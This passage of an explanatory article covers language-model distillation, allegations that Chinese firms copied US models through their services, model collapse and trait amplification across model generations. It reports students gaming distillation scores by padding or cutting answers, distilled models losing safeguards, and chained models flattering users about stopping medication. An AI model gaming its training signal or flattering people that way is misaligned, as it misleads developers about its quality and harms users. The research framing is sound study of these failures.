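The distillation restored most of the lost skill without removing the new knowledge. According to Hugging Face, GLM-5 used the same method on a larger scale. After several stages of reinforcement learning, a final round of distillation from an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the model) recovered abilities that had declined during those stages.

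Ordinary fine-tuning on a model's own answers doesn't work as well. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on answers the model had just written, it became worse at following instructions. Although such answers match the model's behaviour exactly on average, any batch differs a little from that average by chance, so each update changes the model slightly. The recorded answers then no longer match what the model would write, which makes the training off-policy. When a fixed teacher grades fresh answers, later updates correct this drift.

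### Learning from the same model with a hint

Teacher and student can even have the same weights, if the teacher gets more information. Hugging Face describes how Cursor used this method, a form of self-distillation, for its coding model Composer 2.5:

1. The model writes an answer without any hint.
2. A program adds a hint about the desired behaviour to the prompt, and the same model computes its probabilities for every token of that answer.
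3. Training moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint.

Suppose the hint says to check units before calculating. The model starts by converting ounces to grams 60% of the time with the hint and 5% of the time without it. Whenever the student converts first, that choice gets a score of ln(0.6/0.05), or about 2.5. After enough training, the model converts first without the hint.

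Researchers also call this context distillation, because the student learns to behave as if the extra context were still in the prompt. Constitutional AI did something similar off-policy by training a model on its revised answers without the instructions that had produced them. The extra context could also be a long document or a worked solution. But if the context contains facts the student can't work out, training may teach the student to guess confidently, as happens when a model copies a person who has looked up the answer.

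### When a better teacher doesn't help

Li and colleagues found that a teacher with higher test scores sometimes teaches its student nothing. Their clearest experiments used two of DeepSeek-R1's students, with 1.5 billion and seven billion weights, and versions of each trained further with reinforcement learning (RL).

| Student | Teacher | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion after RL | Recovered over 80% of the gap to its teacher |
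| 1.5 billion | 7 billion | Little or no improvement |
| 1.5 billion | 7 billion after RL | Large improvement |
| 1.5 billion after RL | 1.5 billion | Lost everything it had gained from RL |
| 1.5 billion after RL | 7 billion | Fell to about the same level |

In the last row, the teacher scored slightly higher than the student and still made it worse. The loss only moves the student towards the teacher's choice of tokens, whether or not they lead to right answers. Both models were students of R1 and had learned from the same examples, and they apparently gave high probability to much the same tokens on text that the smaller one wrote. The larger model was better at mathematics, but it therefore had nothing new to teach in this way. Unwanted traits, including misalignment, could also pass to a student this way, since the loss doesn't distinguish them from skills.

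A student also tends to learn more from a teacher whose predictions resemble its own. Li and colleagues compared two teachers with similar test scores and four billion weights each. One had gone straight from base model to reinforcement learning, and the other had been through Qwen's full training. A small base model learned more from the first, whose most probable tokens overlapped more with the student's from the start. In successful runs this overlap kept growing, in one case from 72% to 91%, while in failed runs it hardly changed.

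These two conditions are easier to recognise afterwards than to predict. Li and colleagues can measure overlap before training, but they have no separate measure of whether a teacher can teach the student anything new. They infer that from the teacher's history and the student's performance.

*MOPD* reports a similar failure. When the researchers replaced their mathematics specialist with a stronger model of different origin, training became unstable, and one version of the method collapsed after about 18 steps. Wang and colleagues found that a small base model learned less from a strong teacher with four billion weights than from a weaker one with 1.7 billion. A student that had already had further training learned more from the stronger teacher, which suggests that the problem was how much the student and teacher differed.

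The two groups explain such failures differently. In Wang and colleagues' failed runs, the teacher scored wrong answers higher on average than right ones. In Li and colleagues' failed runs, right answers still tended to score higher, as they did with a successful teacher. Li and colleagues suspect that the scores within an answer pulled the weights in conflicting directions and partly cancelled out, but they haven't tested this.

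Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's answers first can help. Li and colleagues did this with 200,000 answers, and the student then learned more from the same teacher than one that skipped this step, and stayed ahead throughout training. Using prompts from the teacher's own training also helped, even when only the wording around each problem changed. But these prompts made the student's output less varied, so they recommend mixing in others.

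Because the student trains on its own text, the teacher has to judge text unlike anything it would write, and the mismatch grows as the answer gets longer. Li and colleagues cut off long student answers at different points and let the teacher finish them. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens it was only two points higher, and agents that work for hours produce far longer records than that. Training worked best with answers limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With a limit of 10,000 or 15,000, it became unstable late in the run. At 15,000, the instability started at the ends of answers and spread towards the beginning.

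### Gaming the score with length

Gu and colleagues noticed in 2023 that a student can also improve its score by shortening its answers. The average score at each position is minus the reverse KL, which is never above zero, so every extra token tends to lower the total. Some of their students learned to give empty answers. Gu and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the total by the length.

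But a student can raise its average score by padding its answer. Suppose a wrong solution has 200 tokens with an average score of −0.5. If the student adds 1,800 tokens of filler that score zero, the average rises to −0.05, although the solution is still wrong. Repetition makes good filler because once a phrase has appeared several times, the teacher also assigns a high probability to it appearing again. Thinking Machines called reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher assigns the behaviour a high probability, but the teacher can also assign a high probability to bad text that it might not have written itself.

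Wang and colleagues observed students raising their average score with answers that were too long or too short. Some wrote longer and longer answers until they hit the length limit without reaching a final answer. Others wrote a safe opening, such as a restatement of the problem, and stopped before the difficult part. In both cases the score kept rising while accuracy fell. *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports runaway answer length in two larger models. One of them still improved slightly on its tasks, so test scores alone may not reveal the problem.

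Sometimes the cause is simply that the teacher and student use different special tokens to end an answer. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) shows that the teacher's scores then penalise the student whenever it stops, so the student learns to go on indefinitely.

Most remedies limit the influence of extreme scores. Wang and colleagues tried cutting off every score beyond a fixed limit, and also compressing them all:

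new score = ± ln(1 + |score|), with the original sign

Compression turns a score of −10 into −2.4 but hardly changes a score of −0.1. It worked better when the teacher and student were similar, while cutting scores off worked better when the teacher was much stronger. In *Demystifying OPD*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) instead mixed other text with the student's own and penalised large departures from a reference model. This prevented the runaway length and improved mathematics results by 7.2% on average.

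## Copying competitors' models through their public services

On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. A company can get these from its own models, but a competitor's model usually returns only finished text, through either a chat website or an API (a service that lets programs send prompts and receive answers). Distilling a competitor's model therefore usually means ordinary training on this text. The researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, prefers to call this training on synthetic data.

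### What the text leaves out

A company can study a competitor's model by sending queries to its public service. It can send as many queries as its budget allows, but it sees only the model's answers, not how the model produces them.

Each answer is a single sample from the teacher's probabilities, so the student learns what the teacher usually writes but little about the less likely options. In the earlier example, a teacher gave a handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3. Someone who saw only the teacher's sampled answers would need about a million of them to see one "3".

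The text is still useful at several stages of training. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, lists four uses: writing new training examples, supplying reasoning traces, cleaning up existing data and grading the student model's attempts. Grading makes some on-policy training possible even without the teacher's probabilities.

Many US companies hide their models' reasoning traces or show only a summary. Without the failed attempts and corrections in a full trace, a student model has to learn how to reach the answer itself, for instance by reinforcement learning, which takes far more computation. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes collected conversations less useful for training. Anthropic gives no figure for this reduction, which probably depends on how many of the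 main steps the summary keeps.

The collected text may also contain few refusals. Anthropic warns that Claude's safeguards against misuse don't transfer to models distilled from it. Models trained on ChatGPT conversations did learn to refuse from them, but a company that collects answers about coding and mathematics will collect very few refusals. Anthropic's experiments found that distillation could help a student model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the training text contained little about either.

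### The allegations and the replies

OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its data to train a model without permission. More detailed allegations came in 2026, most of them from Anthropic, which doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, it accused Alibaba of generating another 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Larger figures followed in September.

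| Anthropic's allegation | Company | Exchanges | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not stated |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not stated |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not stated |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
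| September 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. All the numbers come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest because it competes with these companies and has asked Congress to penalise them. But other US companies have made similar complaints. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* describes a letter from OpenAI to a congressional committee in February 2026 and a Google report of a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to copy Gemini's reasoning.

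The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a student learned. Zhipu used some of its exchanges only to clean up text it had already collected. CNAS cites Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges in the February allegation contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is about 1% or less of the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3, but it is a lot for fine-tuning. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on only 6.4 billion tokens.

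CNAS concludes that the collected text would exceed R1's fine-tuning data by orders of magnitude even if it were divided among the three companies. But MiniMax accounted for almost 80% of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 1%. If exchanges averaged the same length for each company, DeepSeek collected between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than it used to fine-tune R1. However, Anthropic can count only the activity it detected, and its September figure for DeepSeek was 80 times as high.

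The US government made its own accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April White House memo that blamed mostly China-based groups. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop models. They also argued that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data it had acquired by distillation. They thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, but did not accuse it of directing them.

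None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, also objected that the advisory provided no evidence.

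Moonshot had already denied a similar claim about Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that it released on 16 July. Huang Zhenxin, who runs the company's business side, said on 21 July that K3's improvement came from original work on its architecture and not from distilling existing models. UDN's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術* lists the three innovations Huang credited: a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), a more efficient way to process long texts, and a better way to pass information between layers. These innovations could explain a large improvement, but a company could use them and also train on a competitor's answers.

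The evidence about K3 from outside the company is suggestive at best. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. The name could have come from text on the public web, as could the name ChatGPT when DeepSeek's V3 used it for itself. Anthropic has also accused Moonshot of silently forwarding some customers' requests to Claude, so Claude may have produced some of the answers that seemed to come from Kimi. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes researchers who saw no good evidence for the distillation claims.

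In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, none of which depend on any accuser's data. The Straits Times carried the report as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models.

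These documents show that training on US models' answers is common in China and that researchers often do it openly, but they don't confirm the covert campaigns. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but contain no instructions for companies to distil American models. In talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended the technique as standard and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no specific commitments.

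### How much capability comes this way

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models are about three to six months behind the best American ones, and that Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. On that estimate, distillation accounts for somewhat less than three to six months of progress. It could then be the main reason the gap is so small, even though most of what Chinese models can do comes from other sources. Without distillation, a model now six months behind could be about a year behind,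 but it would still have matched the progress made before then.

Nobody has directly measured how much the collected text improves Chinese models. CNAS explains that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without that text, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't isolate the effect. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science than on abstract puzzles, perhaps because coding and science skills are easier to copy, or because the companies put more effort into skills they can sell.

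The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models' steady lag of a few months behind American ones points to repeated copying rather than independent innovation. But companies that copied only the ideas behind new American products, without training on their output, could lag just as steadily. AI Under Heaven, a newsletter about Chinese AI, describes this kind of imitation, in which Chinese equivalents appear four to six months after a US company launches a model with a new feature.

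Distillation probably saves the most computation when it replaces reinforcement learning and related techniques, which now use more than half of American companies' computing resources, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times. Thinking Machines found that copying the result of such training took a small fraction of the original computation, but its student model had access to the teacher model's probabilities, which a competitor's student doesn't.

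*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by an AI researcher, argues that the effect is smaller. It says that text from a stronger model gives a student model a good starting point for reasoning, but that Chinese companies probably wouldn't be badly hampered without it, because they have to do their own reinforcement learning either way.

China's own research is strong. DeepSeek, for instance, invented a widely admired method for making models more efficient. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, measured by papers at a leading conference, though that figure includes people who work in the US. China is constrained more by computing power than by research talent, since each of the American technology giants has a larger stock of advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that companies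 with less computing power are unlikely to find software innovations much faster than companies with more.

Anthropic says its recent countermeasures have cut the amount of text that distillers collect by 90–99%, which may provide a better test of Khan's claim. If Khan is right, Chinese models should fall further behind in the coming months, unless their developers can get enough text from other American models or have already stored what they need.

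### ByteDance's ban

In July, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the company's AI division not to distil any model from outside the company. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude's existing abilities would at best keep closing the gap, and that it would be "difficult to truly surpass" the original by copying it. AI Under Heaven also cites The Information's different explanation, that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House.

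Zhang acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. This is some evidence that distillation helps, but it is unclear how much the new rule changed, because ByteDance had already banned distilling closed models (those whose weights are not public) in 2023.

A model that starts by imitating can still overtake its source, as AlphaGo did when it surpassed people. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, whereas a company that wants to overtake the best language models has to build its own tasks and rewards, and needs the computing power to use them. Zhang's argument makes sense as a claim about where a company puts its effort. If a company always gets new abilities from a competitor, it has less reason to build the means of discovering them. ByteDance can afford this choice more easily than most, because its other businesses bring in money while its models catch up.

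### Countermeasures and the law

Anthropic uses software to detect suspicious patterns of requests, bans the accounts involved, and sometimes asks users to verify their identity. It also charges for some requests that Claude refuses, which makes failed attempts at distillation expensive. These measures might cost it about 5–7% of its revenue. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also begun sharing information about distillation attempts.

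The September advisory suggested that companies could subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that an ordinary customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

Distillation itself is legal and common. Some companies offer tools that let customers distil their models. Restrictions on it come mainly from contracts. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without permission. In Caixin's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), a Chinese specialist in intellectual property says that US companies have lobbied the government instead of suing because neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

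US export controls don't solve the problem either. Kevin Wolf, a former US official in charge of them, said that sending a model questions through an API does not count as exporting it (Osmonbekov, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, 2026). Bills in Congress would add restrictions and penalties, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions for distillation that amounts to theft. Other American companies worry that the government will go too far. Caixin reports that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a letter in July asking policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised collection of data.

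Critics also accuse the American developers of a double standard, because they trained their own models on other people's work without permission. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books. Music publishers are suing it for over $3 billion, and OpenAI faces a group of copyright cases in New York. Anthropic argues that training on copyrighted works is fair use, partly because it doesn't prevent the sale of the originals. A distilled model, by contrast, may compete directly with the model it copies, although many writers and musicians say that models trained on their work compete with them too. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their use of other people's work differed from what they accuse Chinese companies of doing, and got no reply.

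American companies learn from Chinese models too. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. This was lawful because Kimi is an open model. If the allegations against Moonshot are right, Inkling may have learned partly from Claude or GPT through Kimi, although the terms of both would have restricted Thinking Machines from training on them directly.

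## Models trained on model output over many generations

If Inkling did learn from Claude through Kimi, it was the third model in a chain. Longer chains are likely because companies collect much of their training text from the web, where models now write a lot of the text. Up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora comes from AI, according to research that Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) cite in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* A flaw too small to notice in one model might grow or fade as each new model trains on the output of the last.

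### Rare cases disappear first

Suppose each cook in a long series learns only by watching the previous one for 100 evenings. The first cook makes fish pie on 1% of evenings. The second cook has a 37% chance of never seeing it, in which case no later cook will make it either. If the second cook sees it three times, they will make it on 3% of evenings. The shares of all the dishes drift this way until only one is left. The chance that this dish is fish pie is 1%, the same as its original share.

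Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, use the term "model collapse" for the degradation that occurs when models learn from earlier models' output. They first described it in a 2023 preprint. Models first lose rare cases. Later, their output has little variety and may hardly resemble the original data. Collapse can happen because each model learns from a limited sample, because it can't represent the data exactly, or because training doesn't find the best weights. Limited samples alone can cause it.

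Larger samples slow this down. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that if a word occurs c times in the original text, its chance of surviving k rounds is at least:

1 − e^(−c/k)

A word that occurs ten times therefore has at least a 63% chance of surviving ten rounds. A word that occurs 1,000 times is almost certain to survive 100 rounds.

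### Refitting a bell curve

The same thing happens to quantities such as roasting temperatures. Suppose a model can learn only a bell curve (a Gaussian), which has an average and a variance, the average squared distance from that average. In each round, the model produces 100 numbers, and the next model fits a new curve to them. The usual estimate of the variance from n numbers is:

new variance = Σ (x − average of the sample)² / n

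This estimate is slightly too small, because the numbers are closer to their own average than to the true one. On average:

expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

With 100 numbers, each round multiplies the expected variance by 0.99, so after 100 rounds about 37% of it (0.99^100) is left. Most chains end with less than that, because a few with a large variance pull up the average. Half of all chains end with less than about 13% of the original variance.

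Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the estimate and keeps the expected variance constant. But Suresh and colleagues proved that even then the variance in practically every chain eventually shrinks to zero. Chance makes the variance rise in some rounds and fall in others, and a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original. Even with the correction, the median chain has only about 36% of its original variance after 100 rounds.

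The number of rounds this takes grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. With a million numbers per round, the expected variance would fall by only 0.01% in 100 rounds. Limited samples alone would therefore take a very long time to ruin a model trained on billions of tokens.

### Collapse in a language model

Shumailov and colleagues saw much faster damage in OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then had it write a continuation for every 64-token passage. They trained the next model on these continuations and repeated the process for each later generation.

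The first model had a perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, of 34 on real articles. Later models that trained on none of the original articles scored 20 to 28 points higher, which is worse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was minor when a random 10% of the original articles was kept in each round, but those models also trained for ten passes instead of five, so the results aren't perfectly comparable.

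Shumailov and colleagues probably made the collapse faster by generating text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Like a low temperature, beam search removes unusual wording in every round. It also made the text repetitive, and when they penalised the repetition, the models did even worse.

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) separates the effect of copying from the effect of favouring probable text. Training a model on exact random samples of its own output produces no change on average, and with a single pass over such samples, the model's confidence stayed level for five rounds. Self-training that did change the model mostly affected its overall confidence, and affected its knowledge much less. Rescaling the model's raw scores after training can correct that kind of overconfidence.

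### Keeping the old data

Companies don't usually discard their old data when they train a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that model collapse depends on discarding it. They compared models trained only on the previous model's output with models trained on the original data plus the output of every earlier model.

Their mathematical case is linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The first model's error comes from the noise in the real data. If each round replaces the data, each new round of noise adds the same amount of error again. If the data accumulate, the new data in round i make up only 1/i of the total, so their noise shifts the result only 1/i as far, and the squared error they add is 1/i² as large. After n rounds, the total is:

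error = first model's error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace them with a larger set each round | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The middle column uses as much data as the last column, but all of it comes from the latest model. More data therefore slows the growth of the error, but keeping the old data stops it. In round 100, the original data make up only 1% of the accumulated set.

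*Context Collapse* (2026) finds a similar difference for bell curves. If each round discards the earlier data, the sample size has to grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds to keep the variance from vanishing. Adding the same amount of data each round is enough if the earlier data is kept. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) derives a precise condition for avoiding collapse as the share of real data shrinks towards zero.

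Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on simple children's stories. Replacing the stories in every round made the models steadily worse, and it did so faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1. When the stories accumulated, each new model was as good as the previous one or better. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data in this test were already a model's output.)

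The results for other kinds of data were less clear. A model that generates molecular shapes stayed about equally accurate over eight rounds of accumulation, but the error of a model that generates faces kept rising slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a different image model, trained on far less data, deteriorated quickly even though the data accumulated.

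In the regression case, the error is bounded, but the last model's error is still up to 64% higher than the first one's. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another regression analysis in which even a small, constant share of synthetic data does lasting harm as the dataset grows. It also expresses doubt that results about linear regression apply to modern generative models. Keeping real data seems to be a good defence against collapse, but it doesn't make model-written text as useful as human text.

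### Selecting the better outputs

Training on selected outputs can make a model better than the one that wrote them. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right, and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers but only 20% of its wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 87% are right (0.54 out of 0.62). If the next model gets 87% of questions right and the checker works equally well on its answers, 97% of its accepted answers will be right. A checker that accepts right and wrong answers equally often leaves the share of right answers at 60%. One that accepts half the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, perhaps because the wrong ones sound more confident, lowers it to 52%.

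*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that verification can prevent model collapse. DeepSeek's rejection sampling, for example, verifies outputs by testing their final answers.

*AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, an essay, gives several reasons why a model can learn from the output of a model like itself. If a person picks the best of 1,024 outputs, the choice can add as many as ten bits of information that the model didn't have, equivalent to the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. Outputs can also save computation. Everything in a record of a strong chess program's games follows from the rules, but a student that learns from the record doesn't have to repeat the program's search. AlphaGo Zero improved in this way by training on the results of its own search.

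The essay also says that the collapse results don't apply to real training, because no company discards all its real data and trains on random outputs alone. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to real training in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*. They took OLMo-2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, already trained on a large amount of real text, and trained them further on a billion tokens of the models' own output. They did this three times.

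The models got slightly worse. The smaller model's average score on six tests fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on how much real text its prompts contained. The larger model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Their perplexity on the original training text was also worse after three rounds, although in one setting the larger model's improved after the first round. By comparison, training on a billion tokens of real text improved the smaller model and left the larger one's average almost unchanged.

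Nakamura and colleagues also tried selecting text by how predictable it was to the model, for one round with the smaller model, but this didn't raise the average either. They conclude that the self-improvement other projects report probably comes from what people put into the process, such as well-chosen tasks and filters. A model's own confidence isn't a good substitute for this human input. In a small test, *Temperature, Not Knowledge* found that selecting data by confidence made overconfidence worse.

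A filter works better if it tests whether the text is useful for a task. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two seven-billion-parameter models on their own output for ten generations, in English, German and Turkish. Compositionality, which is how regularly the meaning of a phrase follows from its parts, rose at first and then fell. Drawing on research into how languages change as people pass them on, they argue that each new learner favours simple, regular patterns, and that without any need to communicate, this simplification goes too far and useful distinctions disappear. Filtering by success at a task kept compositionality high, while removing text at random did not.

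### Models trained on each other's output

Collapse experiments usually follow one model and its descendants, but text on the web comes from many models. Vu and colleagues therefore studied models that train on each other's output. In one experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model with a billion weights. Both copies learned from the same books, but one also learned from science questions and the other from school mathematics problems.

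In each round, the models completed prompts from their own specialist datasets, and the completions went into a shared pool. Both models then trained on a mixture of their original data and the pool. The table shows the results after 15 rounds. Lower loss means better performance. The maximum similarity is 1, which means the measure detects no difference in meaning between the two models' answers to the same prompts.

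| | At the start | Original data only | Half from the pool | Pool only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model's loss on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics model's loss on mathematics | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model's loss on mathematics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics model's loss on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Similarity on science questions | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
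| Similarity on mathematics problems | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Similarity on the shared books | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

When half of its training data came from the pool, each model became much better at the other's subject and lost almost nothing in its own. Neither model trained directly on the other's specialist dataset. When all of its training data came from the pool, the mathematics model became much worse at mathematics. Vu and colleagues found similar patterns with a larger Llama model, an older model from Meta, and groups of three models.

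The models also became more alike. Some of this would have happened without the pool, because their answers about the shared books became more similar even when they trained only on their original data. But the pool also made their answers converge on the specialist subjects, where they would otherwise have drifted apart. If this also happens between companies' models, people who ask several of them for a second opinion may get the same mistake from each.

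All the new data in these experiments came from the models, but a real collection of web pages would also include new human writing. The models started from the same network and differed only in their fine-tuning, so models from different companies may not converge as easily.

### Whether traits grow

A chain of models could also pass on a trait, such as flattery, and might strengthen it each time. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this with Qwen and Llama models. ("Idempotent" describes an operation that changes nothing further when repeated.) They chose seven traits:

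- a mystical, emotional manner
- bad advice, such as putting a whole bonus into one start-up
- hopelessness
- superstitious optimism about luck
- flattery
- pessimism about Nvidia's shares
- contempt for people

Roe and colleagues gave a model one of these traits by training it on a few examples. This seed model then wrote text, the next model trained on that text, and the process repeated. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how strongly each generation showed the trait, on a scale from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if its rating was at least 15 points above the seed model's in any round from the fourth onwards.

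The researchers used three kinds of training. In the first two, models learned from answers to users' questions or from free-form documents. Each generation normally started from the original model, so the trait could pass on only through the text. In most runs, the trait stayed about as strong or faded. With enough examples per round, the mystical manner lasted for 20 rounds without getting stronger.

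Amplification occurred in only 12 of the 270 document-training trials, and small changes could remove it. In answer training, the belief in luck grew stronger when the seed model had trained on 24 examples but almost disappeared when it had trained on 26. Roe and colleagues repeated the answer-training runs in which traits had grown. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs that used the same seed model with new random choices afterwards, but in only one of 170 runs that used a retrained seed model.

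That last figure may understate how often amplification occurs. The seed models had so few examples that retraining often failed to give them the trait, which left nothing to amplify. Hopelessness grew again in 36 of 60 runs that kept the original seed model.

Models that developed an extreme trait often became incoherent. One model that expressed a belief in luck ended up writing almost nothing but emojis, and models that expressed hopelessness repeated apologies. Developers would notice this quickly. But models that flattered users remained fluent while praising them for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils, so developers can't rely on incoherence to reveal an extreme trait.

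### Why preference training is different

Traits grew much more reliably with the third kind of training, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Roe and colleagues always marked the latest model's answer as preferred over the original model's, as might happen if users consistently liked the newest version best. Each round of training started from the previous round's weights.

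A simplified calculation shows why this can strengthen a trait. Suppose 10% of the original model's answers mention luck, compared with 30% of the seed model's. The odds are 1/9 and 3/7. DPO includes a penalty for moving away from the weights at the start of the round. If training reaches its ideal result and the penalty has a strength of one, then:

new odds = odds at the start of the round × (odds in preferred answers / odds in rejected answers)

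The preferred answers come from the seed model and the rejected ones from the original model. If training continues from the seed model, the next model's odds of mentioning luck are 3/7 × (3/7)/(1/9), or about 1.65, so 62% of its answers mention it. After another round, 96% do. If training instead restarts from the original model, the odds are 1/9 × (3/7)/(1/9) = 3/7, so the share stays at 30% however many times the process repeats.

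With a weaker penalty, even starting again from the original model would amplify the trait in this calculation. Real training usually stops well before the ideal result, so the calculation shows only the direction of the effect. In the experiments, starting again prevented most of the amplification. The one exception combined a large dataset with a learning rate (the size of each training step) that never decreased, and even there the trait stopped growing after the second round.

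Starting each model from the previous model's weights doesn't seem to be enough to cause amplification. Roe and colleagues found none when they did this with document training. Ordinary training on a model's text moves the next model towards a fixed target, whereas preference training also pushes it away from the original model in every round.

The models with amplified traits also remained fairly coherent, although their sentences became much shorter. Preference training is therefore the more realistic danger, especially for traits that users tend to like, such as flattery. Companies could limit this danger by restarting from an earlier model more often, though they would have to repeat other training.

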